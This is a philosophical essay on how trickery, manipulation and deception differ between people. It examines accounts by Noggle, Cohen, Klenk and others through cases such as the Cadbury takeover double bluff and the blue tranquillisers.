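Bob got Alice to stop believing in her dragon by giving her a false premise and letting her draw the conclusion herself. Her conclusion was true, so on the traditional definition he deceived her about motor oil but not about the dragon. Many people would still say he tricked her into giving up that belief. "Trick" is a looser word than "deceive", and writers use it in at least three ways.

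Some treat trickery and lying as the two ways to deceive. In this sense, to trick someone is to intentionally cause her to have a false belief without saying anything false. Kant's householder tricks the thief, and Mary tricks John with her true remark about Valentino's illness. Bob does not trick Alice, because he lies to her.

On the Trickery Account of manipulation, to trick someone is to lead her into a faulty state of mind, which need not be a belief. By this definition, every successful lie is a trick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds an early version of the account in a 1980 paper by Vance Kasten, whose examples include misleading people into inappropriate guilt. Robert Noggle, Claudia Mills and Anne Barnhill later developed similar views. Mills's is the narrowest, since she holds that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones.

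In the widest sense, to trick someone is to get a result through her own inferences, whether or not they are sound. Philosophers who study this kind of influence usually call it manipulation. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) questions the dominant view that manipulators must bypass or subvert the target's rational capacities. Massimo Renzo thinks that manipulators use those capacities to make the target respond badly to her reasons.

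Neither philosophers nor ordinary speakers have settled on one meaning of "trickery". The widest sense seems too wide, since it counts the father with the broken china as a trickster. The narrowest sense excludes confidence tricks that involve a lie, though these are the first examples many people would think of.

### Noggle's standards for belief, desire and emotion

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. It defines acting manipulatively as trying to move someone's levers away from their ideal settings, or further from them, since few people's levers are ideally set already.

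A belief should be true. A swindler who poses as a police officer and asks a woman to withdraw her savings is trying to make her fall short of this standard. People should also attend to a belief if and only if it is true and relevant to their situation. A red herring can make someone violate this standard even if it is true. Flooding someone with facts until she can't concentrate on the important ones can do the same, and so can leaving out a fact she needs, as when a charity doesn't mention that most donations go on overheads.

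Someone can misdirect another person's attention without giving him a false belief. In one of Noggle's examples, two rivals for a woman's affection are having dinner with her. One is a chemist whose habit of ruminating about his work annoys her. The other mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing that it will start him ruminating. The chemist may be grateful for the news, but his rival thinks the chemist shouldn't be attending to chemistry just then.

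A desire should match what a person believes she has most reason to do. Satan tempts Christ, who is fasting in the wilderness, by truthfully reminding him that he is hungry and could turn the stones into bread. Satan wants Christ to desire food more than he desires to continue the fast, although Christ believes he has more reason to continue. Noggle also mentions a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. If they conditioned him, they made him want to move without convincing him that he had a reason to.

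An emotion should rest on true beliefs and suit the situation. If Mary has to cancel a picnic, Peter may reasonably feel sad. Paul dislikes Mary and wants Peter to dislike her too, so he tries to make Peter angry with her instead. If Paul succeeds, Peter will have the wrong emotion even if he knows exactly why Mary cancelled.

Noggle takes a further standard from Ronald de Sousa, who argued that emotions direct attention. Fear makes a person notice an approaching tornado. Emotions work well when they make things stand out in proportion to their relevance. Suppose Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant, and it is Gretel's turn. She wants Lebanese food, and Hansel, who wants Chinese, sulks. Gretel already knows what he wants. He is trying to make it count for more in her decision than it should. In another example, Jill is afraid of losing her job. While she and Jack are discussing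 whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the possible layoffs, hoping that she will be too anxious to resist him.

Guilt can be misplaced in the same way. A woman may turn down an invitation, know she was entitled to, and still feel guilty when her friend sighs about it. If the friend sighed to make her feel guilty, and thinks she has nothing to feel guilty about, he has acted manipulatively on Noggle's account, even if she doesn't believe she did anything wrong.

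### Why a sincere fanatic does not trick

People disagree about which facts are relevant and which emotions are appropriate, so Noggle has to say whose standards count. He doubts there are objective standards for every emotion. If the target's own standards counted, the influencer often couldn't tell whether he was manipulating her, because he might not know her standards. Noggle therefore uses the standards that the influencer thinks apply to the target.

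Let S(b) mean that b is in some state of mind, and let F(S, b) mean that this state falls short of what is ideal for b. On Noggle's account, a acts manipulatively towards b if a acts on an intention that meets two conditions:

- I(a, S(b))
- B(a, F(S, b))

These resemble two conditions for deceiving, I(a, B(b, p)) and B(a, ¬p). But "act manipulatively" describes an attempt, so it is more like "lie" than "deceive", as Noggle intends. A manipulator aims at what he believes to be a fault, even if it isn't one.

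One person can therefore manipulate by doing exactly what another does innocently. If someone describes starving children in vivid detail to make his listener as sad as he thinks she ought to be, he is appealing to her emotions but not manipulating her. He would be manipulating her if he thought the children's suffering had no bearing on her decision and described it only to distract her.

Noggle applies the same reasoning to a racist who stirs up racial fear. If the racist sincerely thinks the fear is appropriate, he is not trying to lead his listeners astray, so he neither manipulates nor tricks them. Noggle thinks a sincere racist may be worse than someone who only pretends to be one, because he really holds those beliefs. But accusing him of manipulation would be like accusing someone of lying for saying something false that he believes. The racist would trick his listeners if he frightened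 them with a story about a crime that he knew had never happened.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, objects that Noggle's account clears too many people of manipulation. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks to a student in an elaborately condescending way to make her afraid of his own group, because he thinks that fear is the ideal state for someone like her. On Noggle's account, the principal doesn't manipulate her. Another character, Egon, thinks that other people's minds are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests, so he never believes that he is leading people astray when he influences them for his own benefit. Werner finds it odd that the more self-centred someone's view of other people is, the harder it is to call him manipulative.

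Noggle could reply that Egon is still manipulative when he lies, because the standard for beliefs is truth and Egon knows that what he says is false, however convenient he finds it. This reply doesn't cover Egon's appeals to emotion or the case of the principal. It seems wrong to deny that the principal is manipulating his student, but less wrong to deny that he is tricking her, because he means everything his manner conveys.

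Werner's other examples concern people who act against their own principles by helping their victims. Suppose the principal still believes that the student ought to remain uneducated, but helps her out of professional habit. By his standards he is leading her astray, so he seems to be manipulating her by teaching her properly. One could answer that someone who acts from habit doesn't intend the result. But if he takes pity on her for an afternoon and sets out to encourage her, he intends her to be in a state that he thinks is bad for her, and both of Noggle's conditions hold.

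In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk asks whether a manipulator must intend the target's state of mind to be faulty, or need only intend a state that happens to be faulty. If he must intend the fault, the principal is not manipulating, but perhaps neither is Hansel, who wants a Chinese meal and has no particular wish for Gretel to reason badly. If he need not, both are manipulating. A better test is whether the plan depends on the fault. Hansel's does, because Gretel will give up her turn only if she gives his wishes too much weight. The principal is wrong about what is good for the person he is encouraging, but his encouragement would work just as well if he were right.

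Werner also doubts that Noggle's account can guide someone who wants to avoid manipulating people. Under that account, she must judge what is ideal for the other person by her own standards. She may ignore how much their needs and commitments differ if she only imagines herself in the other person's place, but if she adopts all of that person's values, she is no longer using her own. Werner reports that Noggle, in a later paper, suggested keeping the influencer's standards for judging individuals and using objective ones for questions of public policy, such as whether doctors may steer patients' choices. Werner replies that "manipulation" would then mean different things in ethics and in policy.

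### Pressure and weakness of will

People commonly call a teenager manipulative if he nags his mother for a new phone, and they say the same of someone who threatens to sulk and really will. Neither of them is misleading anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rival accounts that treat manipulation as pressure short of coercion. In an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he should take it, but he agrees in order to stay on good terms with the doctor.

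Some philosophers join the two ideas with "or". Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. But this leaves it unclear why people use a single word for such different things. Noggle's answer, in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), is that all manipulation is an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. He argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts from weakness of will, or akrasia, which means she does something although she believes she has more reason to do something else. Suppose the mother thinks that she shouldn't buy the phone, but buys it after a week of nagging. She has made a mistake, though not about any fact. Trickery produces a different kind of mistake, a faulty state of mind.

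Noggle calls this the Mistake Account. In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, he argues that all ordinary forms of manipulation, from flattery to emotional blackmail, induce mistakes. His latest statement of the theory, an article posted in March 2026 among the Journal of Practical Ethics' *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026), presents its four main elements. The journal lists the article in a special issue with a commentary by Shlomo Cohen. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle concedes that the claim about weakness of will may not convince everyone, and cites Cohen's book on this point.

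There is good reason for doubt, because the mother may decide that a week of peace is worth the price of a phone. If so, she does what she thinks best, and the teenager gets his phone without any weakness on her part. In one of Klenk's examples, Mark, a horrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. She would have to be very sure he was bluffing to think she had more reason to leave the food. In another, Taylor hates drinking but joins in because he is afraid of losing his cheap room in a fraternity house, which may be a sensible choice. Noggle could say that these people face mild coercion rather than manipulation. That would make the theory consistent, but the theory would no longer cover some of the cases it was meant to explain.

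Few people would say that the teenager tricked his mother or that Mark tricked Carola. These cases show that not all manipulation is trickery, so they are not an objection to a definition of trickery.

Klenk gives two further kinds of counterexample that are closer to trickery. In the first, a politician makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents, expecting their protests to win him votes. They become angry, as he planned, but anger is an appropriate response to such remarks, so he hasn't led them into a faulty emotion. In the second, a school cafeteria manager puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. He wants them to eat salad and doesn't care whether they choose it for a bad reason.

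A defender of Noggle might say that the politician's opponents do violate a standard, the one against acting on insincere influences. Klenk answers that this comes close to a vicious circle, because manipulation would then be the attempt to make someone violate a rule against being manipulated. He proposes looking at what the manipulator fails to care about. A persuader chooses a method because it will help the other person see her reasons, and would choose another if it didn't, while a manipulator chooses whatever works. Klenk calls this negligence, and it covers the nagging teenager, the politician and the cafeteria manager.

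Negligence is a poor account of trickery, though it may be a good account of manipulation. The forger who drills a hole in his table has thought hard about what the buyer will take to be a reason. A parent who sings to get a toddler into the bath may not care whether the song reveals any reason for bathing, but she hasn't tricked the child.

### Influence that has to stay hidden

Klenk's politician depends on concealment, which Noggle's standards leave out. If his opponents knew that he wanted them to protest, they might stay quiet. Several writers define manipulation by this kind of concealment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Alan Ware held in 1981 that the target of manipulation doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which the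 target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

Alan Strudler describes a manipulator as changing someone's behaviour through a chain of events that has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". He calls this description sufficient though not exhaustive, and it is more precise than Ware's. A patient may have no idea how her doctor's calm voice reassures her, but she would probably still feel reassured if the doctor explained it, so the effect doesn't depend on her ignorance.

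The usual objection to requiring hidden influence is that people notice guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, and often give in anyway. Noggle had already pointed out that someone can be quite aware that another person is tempting her or playing on her emotions. Radim Belohrad and Gregory Whitfield try to avoid this objection by requiring the manipulator to hide his intention instead of the influence. Belohrad says the manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones, and Whitfield says he uses methods that make his intentions deniable. But the teenager's intention to get a phone is obvious.

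Werner reports another answer from Susser and his co-authors, who classify open influence as either coercion or persuasion, though perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. This doesn't fit a guilt trip very well, because a friend who sighs heavily isn't offering an argument, and it would be strange to call the sigh coercion. Hidden influence therefore seems too narrow as an account of manipulation. It is more promising as an account of trickery, because a guilt trip that the target sees through from the start doesn't seem to be a trick.

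### A nested condition for trickery

These accounts suggest a condition that none of these writers proposes in this form. It is a reconstruction, which takes from Strudler the idea that the influence works only in the dark, and from Noggle the idea that the influencer's own view of the matter is what counts. Let q be the result that a wants, which can be a belief, a feeling or an action of b's. Let r be a route by which b's thinking could lead her to it. R(b, r, q) means "b reaches q by route r", K means "knows", and X □→ Y means "if X were the case, Y would be". Then a tries to trick b if a acts on an intention that meets two conditions:

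1. I(a, R(b, r, q))
2. B(a, K(b, I(a, R(b, r, q))) □→ ¬R(b, r, q))

In a trick, a intends b to reach q by a certain route and believes the route would fail if b knew of this intention. The trick succeeds if b reaches q by that route because of what a did. When q is a belief, a's belief about the route is fourth order, like the double bluffer's belief about his captors' suspicions.

The condition correctly classifies several earlier cases. Kant's householder knows that the thief would ignore the packed bag if he knew why it was there, and the forger knows the same about the buyer and the hole. The father with the china doesn't believe this about his wife. She would still have concluded that their daughter broke it if she had known that he left the pieces for her to see. So he didn't trick her, although he used her reasoning.

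Trickery does not require a false belief. Jack presumably thinks that Jill would stop giving in if she knew why he had brought up the lay-offs, and the chemist's rival thinks that the chemist would change the subject, so both are attempting tricks. The teenager expects his nagging to work however well his mother understands it, so he isn't trying to trick her. Hansel is trying to trick Gretel if he is counting on her to take his sulk for real unhappiness. If he expects her to see exactly what he is doing and give in for the sake of a quiet evening, he is only putting pressure on her.

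The Skinner example tests the word "route". If his students simply conditioned him, his reasoning didn't lead him to the hallway, so they manipulated him without tricking him in this sense. Noggle points out that the example would be different if the professor had come to believe that his lecture was clearer or more interesting nearer the door. He would then have been following reasoning that his students had set up, and that reasoning would have failed if he had known about their plan.

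A conjuror can still trick an audience who know that he intends to fool them, because they don't know how. He looks at his left hand so that they will infer that the coin is in it, and they wouldn't make this inference if they knew that he intended it. The condition therefore has to mention the inference that the trickster intends the target to make, as well as the false belief that it leads to.

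The condition is harder to apply to plain lies. A liar intends her hearer to believe p by trusting her, and, like an honest speaker, she usually wants him to know that she intends this. Knowing it wouldn't stop him from trusting her unless he also knew that she believed p to be false. One could include her disbelief in the description of her plan, so that she intends him to reach p by trusting a statement that she believes is false. Then every lie that someone tells in order to be believed is an attempted trick, as on Noggle's account. Or one could keep the condition as it is and say that a bare lie isn't a trick. That fits the common feeling that a trick needs some contrivance, but whether a lie counts as a trick then depends heavily on how one describes the liar's intention.

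It is also too broad. Suppose a father wants his contrary son to read a novel, and knows that the boy would refuse if he found out. So he leaves the book on the kitchen table without a word. The son picks it up, likes the first page and carries on. Both conditions hold, but "trick" seems too strong, because the boy read a good book for the good reason that he was enjoying it. Knowing his father's intention would have made him want to thwart it, but wouldn't have given him any reason to doubt the book. The thief, by contrast, would have had a reason to doubt what the bag seemed to show. So the second condition should require a to believe that the route would fail because b would have reason to distrust it. This brings back some of the difficulty about whose standards count, since a has to judge what would be a reason for b.

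The amended condition may still be too narrow. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% of patients survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A surgeon might use the first wording for that reason, but believe that it works even on patients who know about the effect. By this condition she isn't trying to trick them. One could say that she manipulates them without tricking them, though a patient who found out might not care about the distinction. The condition also excludes a salesman who has noticed that a phrase sells carpets but has never wondered why, because he has no belief about what his customers would do if they knew his intention. Dropping the reference to what a believes would make the condition cover him, along with the firefly that imitates another species.

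### The takeover story, line by line

Glen Newey's story of Sarah, Andrew and the Cadbury shares tests the condition well because Andrew knows so much about what Sarah is trying to do. Let p be "Kraft is about to launch a takeover bid for Cadbury", with Sarah as a, Andrew as b and Charlie as c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the plan as follows.

1. B(a, ¬p) and I(a, B(b, p)). Sarah believes that there is no bid and wants Andrew to believe that there is one, so that he will buy the shares.
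2. B(a, B(b, I(a, B(b, p)))). If Sarah simply tells him p, she expects him to think that she is trying to make him believe it, and to reject it because he distrusts her.
3. Sarah considers a double bluff. She could say ¬p and hope that he believes the opposite, but she thinks this too risky on its own.
4. Charlie tells Andrew p. Andrew trusts Charlie, so B(b, p).
5. Charlie also tells Andrew that Sarah believes there is no bid, so B(b, B(a, ¬p)).
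6. Sarah tells Andrew p. He can now infer that she wants him to believe something that she herself disbelieves, so B(b, I(a, B(b, p))) holds together with B(b, B(a, ¬p)).
7. Andrew concludes that Sarah is wrong about the bid. B(b, p) survives, and he buys.

In the fifth step, Charlie lies about the bid but tells the truth about Sarah, who does believe that there isn't one. What he says about Sarah makes the plan safe. Andrew would normally take a statement from Sarah as a reason to believe the opposite, but Charlie has given him another way to understand it, as a lie by someone who has her facts wrong. Andrew thinks Sarah is in the position of Sartre's prisoner, who meant to mislead his guards and told them the truth by mistake.

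It is less obvious why Sarah needs to speak to Andrew, when he already has Charlie's word. Perhaps her remark makes Charlie look well informed. Charlie has said that Sarah doesn't believe the bid is coming, and a dishonest person who didn't believe it might well say that it was. So when Sarah says it is coming, she seems to confirm his report.

At the sixth step, everything Andrew believes about Sarah's attitudes to the bid is true. His reasoning is also hard to fault, given what Charlie told him, which matters for Cohen's contrast between bad information and bad reasoning. But Andrew doesn't know that Sarah arranged for him to reason this way. She intends him to believe p by trusting Charlie and attributing her own disbelief to ignorance. She must also believe that he would stop reasoning this way if he knew her intention, since he would realise that Charlie was working for her and have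 a very good reason to distrust what Charlie had said. She therefore meets both conditions.

Suppose a trick had to be something that would fail once the target knew what the other person wanted him to believe. This simpler condition would miss Sarah's trick, because Andrew already knows what she wants him to believe. It would also miss the trick played by the friend who painted the tidemark on the cellar wall. The woman knew that he wanted her to think the cellar flooded, but not that he wanted her to rely on having caught him at it.

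The notation also helps with David Simpson's verdict that Sarah is only pretending to lie. She wants Andrew to think that she is trying to pass as sincere:

I(a, B(b, I(a, B(b, B(a, p)))))

This is the intention behind Simpson's "open sincerity", but an ordinary liar also has a simpler intention, I(a, B(b, B(a, p))). Sarah lacks the simpler intention because she needs Andrew not to accept that she is sincere. If he decided that she had become honest and believed in the bid, he would have to wonder why Charlie had told him otherwise.

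Now suppose that Kraft really is about to bid and neither Sarah nor Charlie knows it. Andrew's belief is true, and he may profit from the shares. Sarah has not deceived him about the bid, but she has still tricked him into buying, because he decided to buy by trusting a man she had sent.

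## Whether causing a false belief through bad reasoning counts as deceiving

Andrew reasoned well about the Cadbury shares but reached a false belief because Charlie had given him false information. People also reach false beliefs by reasoning badly from true information, or without reasoning at all. The traditional definition counts the person as deceived in all these cases if someone else caused the false belief on purpose. Three stories about vampires suggest that this definition is incomplete.

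### Three ways to make Ben believe in vampires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Gary Fuller, compares three ways a man could get his friend Ben to believe that there are vampires in England, which the man knows is false. In the first, he gives Ben the belief by operating on his brain. In the second, he gets Ben to read a book that claims to prove it, and the book convinces Ben. In the third, he writes such a book himself, and Ben reads it and believes it. The encyclopedia concludes that the man deceives Ben about vampires only in the third case.

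Let p be "there are vampires in England", with the man as a and Ben as b. In all three stories p is false, B(a, ¬p), I(a, B(b, p)) and B(b, p) hold, and the man's act produces Ben's belief. The traditional definition therefore counts all three as deception. If the surgeon doesn't deceive Ben, the false belief must rest on evidence. Ben has evidence in the second story too, so if that isn't deception either, the deceiver must also have brought the evidence about. Mahon combines the two requirements in his evidence condition, which he adds to the traditional definition:

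a brings about some evidence e in order that B(b, p), and b believes p on the basis of e.

"Evidence" here has to mean something Ben takes to support the belief, rather than good evidence, since the arguments in the book are presumably terrible.

The verdict about the surgeon is hard to dispute, but the verdict about the second story is much less certain. Suppose an art dealer shows a customer a certificate that he knows somebody else forged. He plainly deceives her, although he had no part in making it. One could reply that he does bring about some evidence, because showing a certificate suggests that it is genuine. But a friend who gives someone a book also suggests that it is worth believing, or at least worth reading.

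*The relationship between self‐deception and other‐deception* (Wehofsits, 2023) avoids this problem with a version of the condition that requires the deceiver to provide evidence she believes to be fake or insufficient, no matter who made it. The dealer meets this condition, and so does Ben's friend with either book, but the surgeon does not. This seems an improvement, because the customer would have the same complaint against the dealer whoever had forged the certificate.

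### Blue pills and a scent of pine

Neither version settles whether it counts as deception when one person's interference makes another's reasoning go wrong. In *Manipulation and Deception* (2018), Cohen argues that this is often manipulation without deception. He begins with two rough descriptions of deceiving, "convincing another of a falsehood" and "intentionally causing false beliefs in another". Most definitions follow the second, but he defends the first.

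1. Deceiving someone must engage her judgment, so a surgeon who implants a belief doesn't deceive.
2. A person can make someone's judgment go wrong in two ways. He can feed it false data and let it work normally, or he can disturb how it works, for example by fixing her attention on the wrong things. The first interferes with the content of judgment and the second with its form.
3. Interfering with content is deceiving. Interfering with form is manipulating, which Cohen understands as intentionally influencing someone in a predictable direction by means that compromise good judgment.
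4. Someone can therefore cause a false belief on purpose, through the target's own judgment, and only manipulate her. If so, the traditional definition is too broad.

His first example is a drug company that makes its tranquillisers blue because it knows people associate blue with calm more than they do orange. The public buys more of them than of a rival's orange pills, wrongly believing the blue ones are stronger, although both contain the same drug. In the second example, a homeowner wants to sell his house for more than the market price. He has read about marketing techniques, so he makes the house smell of fresh pine, and buyers overestimate its value.

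Cohen denies that the company or the owner conveys any proposition to the people they influence. Kant's householder conveys one without speaking, because people commonly understand a packed bag to mean that someone is about to travel. Blue may remind people of calm, but nobody understands it to mean "our pills are stronger than our competitor's". Even if a blue pill conveys the proposition that it is blue, that proposition is true, and it isn't the false one that customers come to believe. If nothing relevant has been conveyed, nothing can be untruthful. Pills have to be some colour, and the buyer of the house gets exactly what she saw and smelled, since she is free to keep up the scent of pine. If the owner had concealed a defect, he would have deceived her.

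The company does conceal its reason for choosing blue. Cohen replies that being truthful does not require being open about one's motives, except in special cases. This is plausible for sellers, since nobody expects them to explain every packaging decision.

The pills are a less clear counterexample than they look, because the company may care only about sales. If it knows that blue pills sell and has no view about why, it doesn't intend anyone to believe anything false, so it isn't deceiving anyone under the traditional definition. The case is a counterexample to that definition only if the company intends the false belief. But if a memo from the marketing department read, "Ours are no stronger than theirs, but people will think so if we make them blue," it would be harder to feel sure that the company isn't deceiving its customers. The house example is also less clear than it looks, because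 a buyer who offers more because they like the smell of pine may not have a false belief. Cohen answers that some influences of this kind do work by changing beliefs, and that his argument needs only this.

He also says that if these were deceptions, they couldn't be legitimate marketing strategies. That proves little, because American police may lawfully deceive a suspect by telling him about a fingerprint that doesn't exist.

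The requirement that a proposition be conveyed has a more serious problem. The forger's drill hole deceives the antique buyer, and B's handkerchief deceives the detective, but neither means anything by convention. Even the thief who sees the packed bag thinks he is watching preparations for a journey, not receiving a message about one. If Cohen says that an object conveys whatever a competent observer would infer from it, then a smell of fresh pine might well convey that a house is clean and well kept. If he instead requires a shared convention, he has to say that the forger only manipulates the buyer, which is very hard to believe.

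### Misleading people with the truth

Cohen counts a false implication as a falsehood, so on his view Mary's remark about Valentino's illness is still deceptive. But he holds that if everything a speaker says and implies is true, any false belief the speaker causes must come from disturbing the listener's judgment, and that this is manipulation without deception.

In one of Cohen's examples, a shop has a sign announcing a 3% surcharge for paying by credit card. A second shop has the same terms, but its owner presents them as a discount for cash, correctly expecting most people to conclude that his shop is cheaper. Cohen argues that if the second owner is convincing anyone of a falsehood, so is the first, since their signs give equivalent information.

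This would follow if deceiving depended only on the information given. The brave Blue prisoner and a cowardly one who simply betrayed his army would both say that the tanks were in the mountains, but only the brave one would be trying to deceive his captors. Similarly, the second shopkeeper chose his wording because people would misunderstand it, and the first did not. Cohen adds that if 95% of customers paid by card, the second sign would also be the most natural way to put it. That makes it easier to think the owner is innocent, but he isn't if he chose the wording because customers would misunderstand it.

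Cohen also considers someone who gives so much accurate detail that the hearer can't take it in, as can happen when doctors seek a patient's consent. He thinks it defies common sense to say that someone deceives by telling the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth. But suppose a surgeon mentions a one in ten chance of death on page 31 of a forty-page form, among dozens of trivial risks, so that the patient will miss it and believe the operation is safe. If the patient died, his family would probably say the surgeon had deceived him. That courtroom phrase describes what a witness should say, but whether someone deceives also depends on what she is trying to get her hearer to believe.

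His example of an advertising jingle is better. The advertisement is accurate, but its cheerful tune makes listeners feel good about the product. As a result, they think better of it than the facts warrant, though none of them treats the tune as a reason for their opinion.

The Blue prisoner's double bluff fits neither half of Cohen's distinction. The prisoner tells the truth, so he gives his captors no false data in the sense Cohen needs. He also doesn't make them reason worse, since their judgment seems to be working well when they reject what he says, given what they know about him. In a note, Cohen allows that some double bluffs are deceptions and others are only manipulations, but he leaves open what separates them.

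Cohen also thinks that someone can cause a false belief by telling a falsehood and still not deceive. Suppose A tells B something false that B finds too implausible to believe. B then reasons that A would be taking a mad risk by saying it if it weren't true, and that A doesn't take risks, so B comes to believe it. A planned all this. In Cohen's view, A has only manipulated B, because the falsehood was not the direct cause of B's belief, by which he means whatever the hearer takes to justify her belief.

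This verdict seems wrong. Strudler imagined Kant's thief believing his victim for much the same reason as B, that a frightened man wouldn't risk a lie. It would be odd to tell the thief that his victim had not deceived him about the money. B does treat A's statement as evidence, though he sees it as good evidence only because he thinks A wouldn't risk a lie. A produced that evidence, so the evidence condition correctly counts A as a deceiver.

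### Whether deceiving is morally worse

Cohen thinks that deceiving is normally worse than manipulating, and that much manipulation isn't wrong at all. A duty not to communicate falsehoods is negative because it only forbids something, whereas a duty to make sure that another person's judgment is sound would be positive because it would require helping her. He holds that positive duties are less strict than negative ones, or are not duties at all.

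He supports this by describing how much ordinary life depends on manipulation. People smile to ease a conversation, keep their thoughts to themselves and wait for the right moment to ask a favour. Someone who never did these things would be helpless and unbearable to be around, and she would have very little privacy. The drug company also could not avoid influencing people by confessing why it chose blue, since it would then have to explain the pill's size, the brand name, the box design and the leaflet's wording too, and the result would be comic.

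These examples show that people can't avoid influencing one another by means other than argument, but not that they can't avoid trying to cause false beliefs. A man who smiles at a colleague isn't usually trying to make her believe anything false, so the innocence of his smile is little evidence that the owner who scents his house to make buyers overvalue it is innocent too. The owner is acting to make buyers think less clearly, not merely failing to help them think clearly, and he could avoid this just by leaving the scent out. So any duty he breaks seems to be a negative one.

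Cohen's claim has some appeal, since a box that falsely says "twice as strong" does seem worse than the blue pills. But that may be because the company vouches for the printed claim and customers are likely to rely on it more. The surgeon who hides the risk of death on page 31 knows that his patient is relying on him, and he seems no better than a surgeon who lies about it.

### Deception as covert manipulation

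Krstić and Saville (2019) gave the first reply in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*. They reject the third step of Cohen's argument, along with its accounts of deceiving and manipulating. They argue that to deceive someone who is uncertain, a deceiver must manipulate her response but need not add a false premise to her reasoning. They also argue that manipulators sometimes use a person's reasoning without interfering with it.

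The searcher whom a hostile witness sent south illustrates the first point. She reasoned faultlessly from two true premises, that the witness had said "south" and that most witnesses were honest, yet the witness had misled her on purpose. Sarah's scheme illustrates the second point, since it relied on Andrew to reason well. Krstić and Saville therefore seem right that Cohen's two mechanisms don't cover all the cases.

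They conclude that deception under uncertainty is covert manipulation. *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (Cohen, 2023) quotes them as saying that purposeful manipulation is deception if it is covert and mere manipulation if it isn't. In the pill and scent cases, the company and the owner are therefore deceivers if they aim at the false belief and their customers don't realise what they are doing. A customer who knew about the colour's effect but still couldn't help thinking the blue pills were stronger would be manipulated but not deceived.

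But secrecy can't be the whole difference, because even if Ben's surgeon operates while Ben is asleep and never tells him, the surgeon doesn't deceive Ben about vampires. Krstić and Saville can exclude the surgeon by saying that he bypasses Ben's responses instead of manipulating them, but then they are relying on a distinction between ways of producing a belief, which is what Cohen was trying to supply.

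### Whether either category contains the other

In 2023, Cohen argued that deception and manipulation only partly overlap. He kept his verdict that the drug company in the blue pills case manipulates its customers without deceiving them. He argued against both Krstić and Saville's view that all deception is manipulation and Radim Bělohrad's view that all manipulation is deception. Bělohrad argues that every manipulator hides his real intentions and so gives the target a false belief about his state of mind. On this argument, the drug company deceives its customers about its motives, even if not about its pills.

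Cohen denies both premises, and the objection to the first succeeds. Suppose a mother objects to a minor decision about her daughter's own life by asking, "How can you do this to me after all I went through to raise you?" The daughter sees through this completely but gives in anyway. Bělohrad treats such open cases as coercion, but that is implausible for many of them. Drug companies often hire very attractive sales representatives to visit doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are so attentive and prescribe the drugs anyway, but it would be absurd to say that anyone had forced them.

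His objection to the second relies on a more doubtful case. Isaac has had a stroke and feels worthless. His neighbour Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she remembers that he used to be proud of his carpentry. She knocks on his door and starts to say that she needs a shelf, and he offers to make it before she has finished. Isaac thinks she came because she needed his help, but she came to help him. Cohen says that she intentionally gave him this false belief but didn't deceive him, because what she said was true and neighbours don't owe each other an account of their motives. He adds that a norm requiring one would make it hard to help people without hurting their pride.

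This is a good reason to think Nicole did nothing wrong, but a weaker reason to think she didn't deceive Isaac, since people can deceive each other kindly. If she needed him to misunderstand why she had come, she deceived him about that on the traditional definition, and it seems fair to call it a kind deception.

Cohen argues that not all deception is manipulation. His example is Larry, who tells strangers beautiful false stories because he enjoys inventing them and doesn't care what they believe. Cohen counts this as deception but not manipulation, because Larry doesn't intend to influence anyone. But in 2018 Cohen had described deception as intentionally misleading people by convincing them of falsehoods, and Larry isn't trying to convince anyone. The example works only for readers who think that saying something you know is false, where people expect the truth, is enough to count as deception.

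Cohen's other example is stronger. A passer-by asks grumpy Smith whether a street leads to the market. Smith knows, but to avoid a conversation he snaps, "No clue!" The passer-by believes the lie, but it sounds odd to say that Smith manipulated him. Cohen points out that manipulators pay attention to how their targets think and draw them into a scheme, while Smith wants nothing to do with the man. Cohen grants that this isn't a proof. On Noggle's account, Smith is a manipulator because he intends the passer-by to have a false belief, and anyone who accepts that account has to accept this conclusion even though it sounds odd.

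In the same article, Cohen says that people who deceive without lying are typically manipulating too, because they have to plan how the target will interpret what they say or do. He gives double bluffs as a clear example. If one act can both deceive and manipulate, showing that the company manipulated its customers doesn't show that it didn't deceive them. He therefore has to rest his argument about the pills entirely on the claim that the company conveyed nothing false, which was the weakest part of the argument.

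### Evidence instead of communication

Fallis (2024), in *Deceiving versus manipulating*, agrees with Cohen that someone can intentionally cause a false belief by manipulation that isn't deceptive. He thinks such cases, including the pills and the scent, are even more common than Cohen suggests, especially online. But he rejects the premise that deceiving requires communicating a falsehood, because it excludes clear instances of deception. The forger and the man with the handkerchief would be two such instances if their objects don't convey a proposition. Fallis instead defines deception in terms of evidence.

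Whether the drug company counts as deceiving people under an evidence condition depends on what it means to believe something on the basis of evidence. The company made the pills blue, and the colour led people to think them strong. If everything that influences a belief is evidence for it, then on Mahon's wording the company deceived them. But then a cheerful tune would also be evidence for whatever it inclined its listeners to believe. It is more natural to say that people base a belief on something only if they treat it as a reason, even if they couldn't put the reason into words. The antique buyer treats the hole as a reason when she has her hunch about the table, but most people who buy the blue pills don't treat the colour as a reason to think them strong.

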